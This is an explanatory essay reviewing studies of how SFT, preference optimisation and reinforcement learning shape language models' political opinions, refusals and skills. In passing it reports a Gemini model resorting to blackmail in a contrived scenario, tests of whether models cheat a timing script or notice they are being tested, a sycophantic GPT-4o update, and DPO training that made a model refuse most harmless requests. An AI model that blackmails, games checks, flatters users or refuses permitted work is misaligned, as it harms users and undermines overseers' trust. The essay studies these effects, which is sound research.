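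For SFT, Bhatia and colleagues compared two public datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and 72.3% of its examples on these topics are neutral. An older OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers, more than 60% of which are supportive. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only one point and the supportive share by 15.

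WildChat's effect was almost complete after 9% of the training. The researchers saved the model only every 500 steps, with 128 examples per step, so it had already seen 64,000 examples by the first checkpoint. The experiment therefore supports the claim that demonstrations matter, but it doesn't show that a thousand would have had the same effect.

Of the 500 neutral WildChat examples the researchers sorted, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, so at least some of this reluctance to take sides may have started as a preference in human comparisons before it reached the Llama model through demonstrations.

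### Ordinary comparisons and opposed ones

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with three kinds of preference optimisation: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), DPO and SimPO. PPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses no reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and requires the preferred answer to score higher than the rejected one by a set margin.

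The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a popular dataset in which models wrote and rated the answers, and from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. These are the changes after training on UltraFeedback, in percentage points:

| | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion: support | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Abortion: oppose | +1 | +6 | 0 |
| Immigration: support | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Immigration: oppose | 0 | +10 | −1 |
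| Climate action: support | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| Climate action: oppose | −1 | +10 | −3 |

The researchers describe these changes as minimal. That fits most of the table, but the 27-point rise in support for climate action is not so far below the 38 points that SFT produced on immigration. Preference optimisation usually left the opinions from SFT in place.

Their explanation is that the two answers in a pair usually take nearly the same stance and differ in style or tone, so a preference between them carries little information about values. This is plausible, but the average distance between the answers doesn't measure how consistently one stance wins. Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 pairs about immigration, one answer is supportive and the other is neutral. The average distance is the same whichever answers win. If the supportive answer wins 25 of the 50, the data don't favour either stance.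 If it wins 40, Bradley–Terry gives support a lead of log(40/10), or 1.39 points. At the optimum with $\beta = 1$, that lead would take a model that supports immigration in 20% of its answers, and is neutral in the rest, to supporting it in 50%.

To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues made pairs with opposite values. They took 9,453 prompts and had a large Qwen model write one answer in favour of a position and one against it. In some runs the supportive answer always won, and in others the opposing answer did. The table gives the change in the rewarded stance for the Llama model that had learned from WildChat:

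| Topic and rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration: support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration: oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion: support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion: oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Death penalty: support | 0 | +30 | −1 |
| Death penalty: oppose | +14 | +81 | −1 |

Comparisons can overturn what a model learned from SFT. After DPO, the same model's answers could end up strongly for or strongly against abortion, depending only on which answer in each pair the researchers had marked as preferred.

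The paper's discussion of DPO describes the 46-point change on immigration as a rise in support, but the full results show that opposition rose by 46 points and support fell by six. Bhatia and colleagues also argue that DPO strongly amplifies a stance the model already favours and only partly shifts one it doesn't. However, on six of the 11 topics, rewarding opposition moved the model further than rewarding support did.

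They also write that a smaller $\beta$ keeps a DPO model closer to its reference model. This is probably a slip, since a smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty for drifting from the reference.

A bigger problem is that DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. This may be partly why DPO moved opinions furthest, so the experiment is weak evidence about which algorithm changes values most.

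PPO's results also depended on the earlier demonstrations. In models that had learned from Alpaca, rewarding opposition raised it by 42 points on climate action and by 37 on immigration. The paper reports the same figures for a Llama model and a Qwen model, so at least one set is almost certainly wrong. If either set is correct, a possible reason is that a model trained on Alpaca takes sides more often than one trained on WildChat, which gives PPO more opposing answers to reward.

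### Refusals in Singlish

The contents of the pairs mattered as much in a safety study. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop SEA-Lion, a version of Llama for Southeast Asian languages, from giving toxic answers in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. For unsafe prompts, GPT-4o wrote refusals that served both as demonstrations and as the preferred answers in comparisons, with SEA-Lion's toxic answers as the rejected ones. For harmless prompts, they kept SEA-Lion's original answers, so these prompts produced no comparisons.

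That ruled out DPO on the harmless prompts. The researchers also tried Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which could use both kinds of prompt because it needs only a good or bad label for each answer.

| | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Lion | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
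| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

SFT alone produced most of the improvement. DPO taught the model to refuse 69% of harmless requests, but refusing was always the right choice in its training data, so the method alone may not explain the result. The last two rows compare the same algorithm on different data. It refused 1% of harmless prompts when the training data included harmless requests and 31% when it didn't.

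The toxicity figures are less reliable. After SFT the model refused 98.5% of unsafe prompts, yet a classifier marked 9.8% of its answers as toxic. So at least 8.3% of the answers must have counted as both refusals and toxic, perhaps because they repeated offensive words from the prompt. Small differences in the first column probably mean little. Lim and colleagues claim a 99% reduction in toxicity, but by their own classifier toxicity fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. The 99% seems to refer to refusals.

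### Gemini before reinforcement learning

These experiments used small models and simplified training. In 2026 the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported a test on much larger models. The team fine-tuned pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual demonstrations, then compared them with the released models, which had gone through further training stages, including reinforcement learning.

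The tests covered several kinds of conduct:

- how often the model made the wrong choice in an ethical dilemma, and how often it seemed aware that it was in a test
- how often it answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones that merely looked harmful
- whether it cheated when asked to speed up a program against a timing script it wasn't allowed to edit
- various behaviours in its responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users

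The models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone scored very similarly to the released models throughout. The team had not expected this, and now considers SFT a good stage at which to change Gemini's behaviour.

The report is informal, and Google DeepMind declines to extend the finding to other families of models or to future versions of Gemini. It also doesn't describe what the later stages rewarded. If they mostly rewarded correct code and mathematics, they may have left conduct unchanged because nothing in them was about conduct, much as training on UltraFeedback left most opinions unchanged. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which included a new reward from users' ratings, is a counterexample to any broader claim that later stages don't change conduct.

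Nor does the comparison separate SFT from pretraining. A tendency that was already in the pretrained model would show up in both versions.

### What a teacher passes on

In a follow-up, Google DeepMind found that deleting the demonstrations that contain an unwanted behaviour is often a surprisingly poor way to stop SFT from causing it. All the demonstrations in these experiments came from teachers, which are models whose answers another model learns to imitate.

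The team studied three odd behaviours of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT. It expressed negative emotion when a user kept telling it that it was wrong. It sometimes expressed doubt that the year was 2026 when summarising documents from that year. It also sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario where doing so would serve its goal.

To find the cause, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from the training data for Olmo 3, a model that showed all of these habits less strongly. They trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on those prompts with answers from different teachers. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers, which two other reasoning models had written. Answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 also moved the student's scores towards those of the respective teacher. The prompts were identical,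 so the habits must have come through the answers.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher made little difference. So there is probably no single "Gemini character" that the student either inherits or doesn't.

Next the team mixed answers from the two sources. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer from either source that mentioned a date. What the team did with these few prompts mattered a great deal:

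| Prompts whose answers mention a date | All other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Largely absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Still present |

In the third row, unexpectedly, deleting every example that mentioned a date hardly reduced the confusion, while keeping the prompts and changing the answers removed it. The results for blackmail were similar, with 540 prompts on which a model had played a role. The team thinks Gemini's readiness to play roles leads to blackmail in the artificial scenario.

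Deleting the answers that show a habit leaves the model with no example of how to act in those cases, so it has to generalise from the rest of the data. The remaining answers come from the same teacher and may contain milder forms of the habit. Alternatively, the model may pick up from them a general character that includes the habit. The team couldn't tell which explanation was right. Replacing the deleted answers works under either one because it shows the model what to do instead.

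The blackmail results are less certain than those on dates because they were noisy and almost every change to the data affected them. Adding Gemini's answers to Olmo's on 89 prompts, less than 1% of the total, raised the blackmail rate. The student also blackmailed more often than its teacher, so it didn't simply copy the teacher's rate. Olmo's low rate may reflect a lack of ability, since it almost never identified blackmail as an option.

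These findings cast doubt on the idea that people can make a dataset safe by reading it and removing what they dislike. They are more encouraging for very small sets, where rewriting an answer takes little more work than deleting it. The results may not apply to human demonstrations, because a single teacher model writes every answer with the same habits, while 40 people have different ones. A habit that only one of them has is less likely to leave traces in the others' work. A set written by one person, like the one for PALMS, might be closer to the single-teacher case.

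Training on a teacher model's answers also makes it harder to tell which kind of data is responsible for a behaviour. Google DeepMind suggests that once a teacher has a desired behaviour, perhaps through reinforcement learning, that behaviour is easier to transfer to later models. If a teacher learned politeness from human comparisons and a student then learned it from the teacher's answers, someone who tested the student after each stage of its training would attribute its politeness entirely to SFT.

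### New rules and forgotten skills

Other experiments favour reinforcement learning, at least for skills. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 11 billion parameters under one set of rules and tested it under another. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

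In the hand 2, 3, 9 and king, the training rule counts the king as 10, so 10 + 9 + 3 + 2 makes 24. The new rule counts it as 13, so the same sum makes 27, and the model needs something like (13 − 9) × 3 × 2 instead. The prompt states the rule each time, so the model has the information it needs.

The other task was navigating city streets. The model learned to give directions as compass points and then had to give them as left and right. Each task had a text version and one with pictures.

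| Success under the new rules | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures are the share of individual steps that were correct. The gains from reinforcement learning were modest, especially on cards, and the damage from SFT was more striking. A score of 1.3% is so low that the model was presumably still giving compass points when the prompt asked for left or right.

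Every demonstration followed the same rule, so the model could fit them during SFT without using the rule in the prompt. More varied demonstrations might have prevented this. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalizes better in models that handle both images and text, and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the SFT data. Chu and colleagues also needed some SFT before reinforcement learning to make the format of the model's answers stable enough to train on, which agrees with the cold-start results.

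Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal report a related advantage of reinforcement learning over SFT in *RL's Razor* (2025). When the two methods reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task.

A small example shows why the two methods can move a model by different amounts. Suppose a problem has three correct answers, to which the original model gives probabilities of 6%, 3% and 1%, and it is wrong the other 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer tends to raise all three in proportion, to 60%, 30% and 10%. SFT on demonstrations that always use the third answer raises that one to 100%. Both models are now always right, but their distances from the original are

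$$-\log 0.10 = 2.3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log 0.01 = 4.6$$

The demonstrator chose arbitrarily among correct answers, and copying that choice shifted the model twice as far. Choosing the answer the model was already most likely to give would have caused a smaller shift. Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting, as OpenAI found when InstructGPT's scores fell on some standard tests.

This evidence doesn't contradict the studies of opinions and safety, because the training signals differed. In the card game, a program checked every answer for the same quality the test measured. UltraFeedback's pairs contained very little about immigration, and when Bhatia and colleagues supplied pairs on that topic, opinions changed a lot. The same stage of training can therefore have a large effect on one behaviour and almost none on another.

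Chu and colleagues used no human comparisons, so the advantage they found for reinforcement learning can't be credited to comparisons. Much of the benefit probably comes from letting the model learn from its own attempts, which DPO on a fixed set of pairs doesn't do. A developer can therefore use comparisons and miss this benefit, or get it without them by using a program that checks answers.
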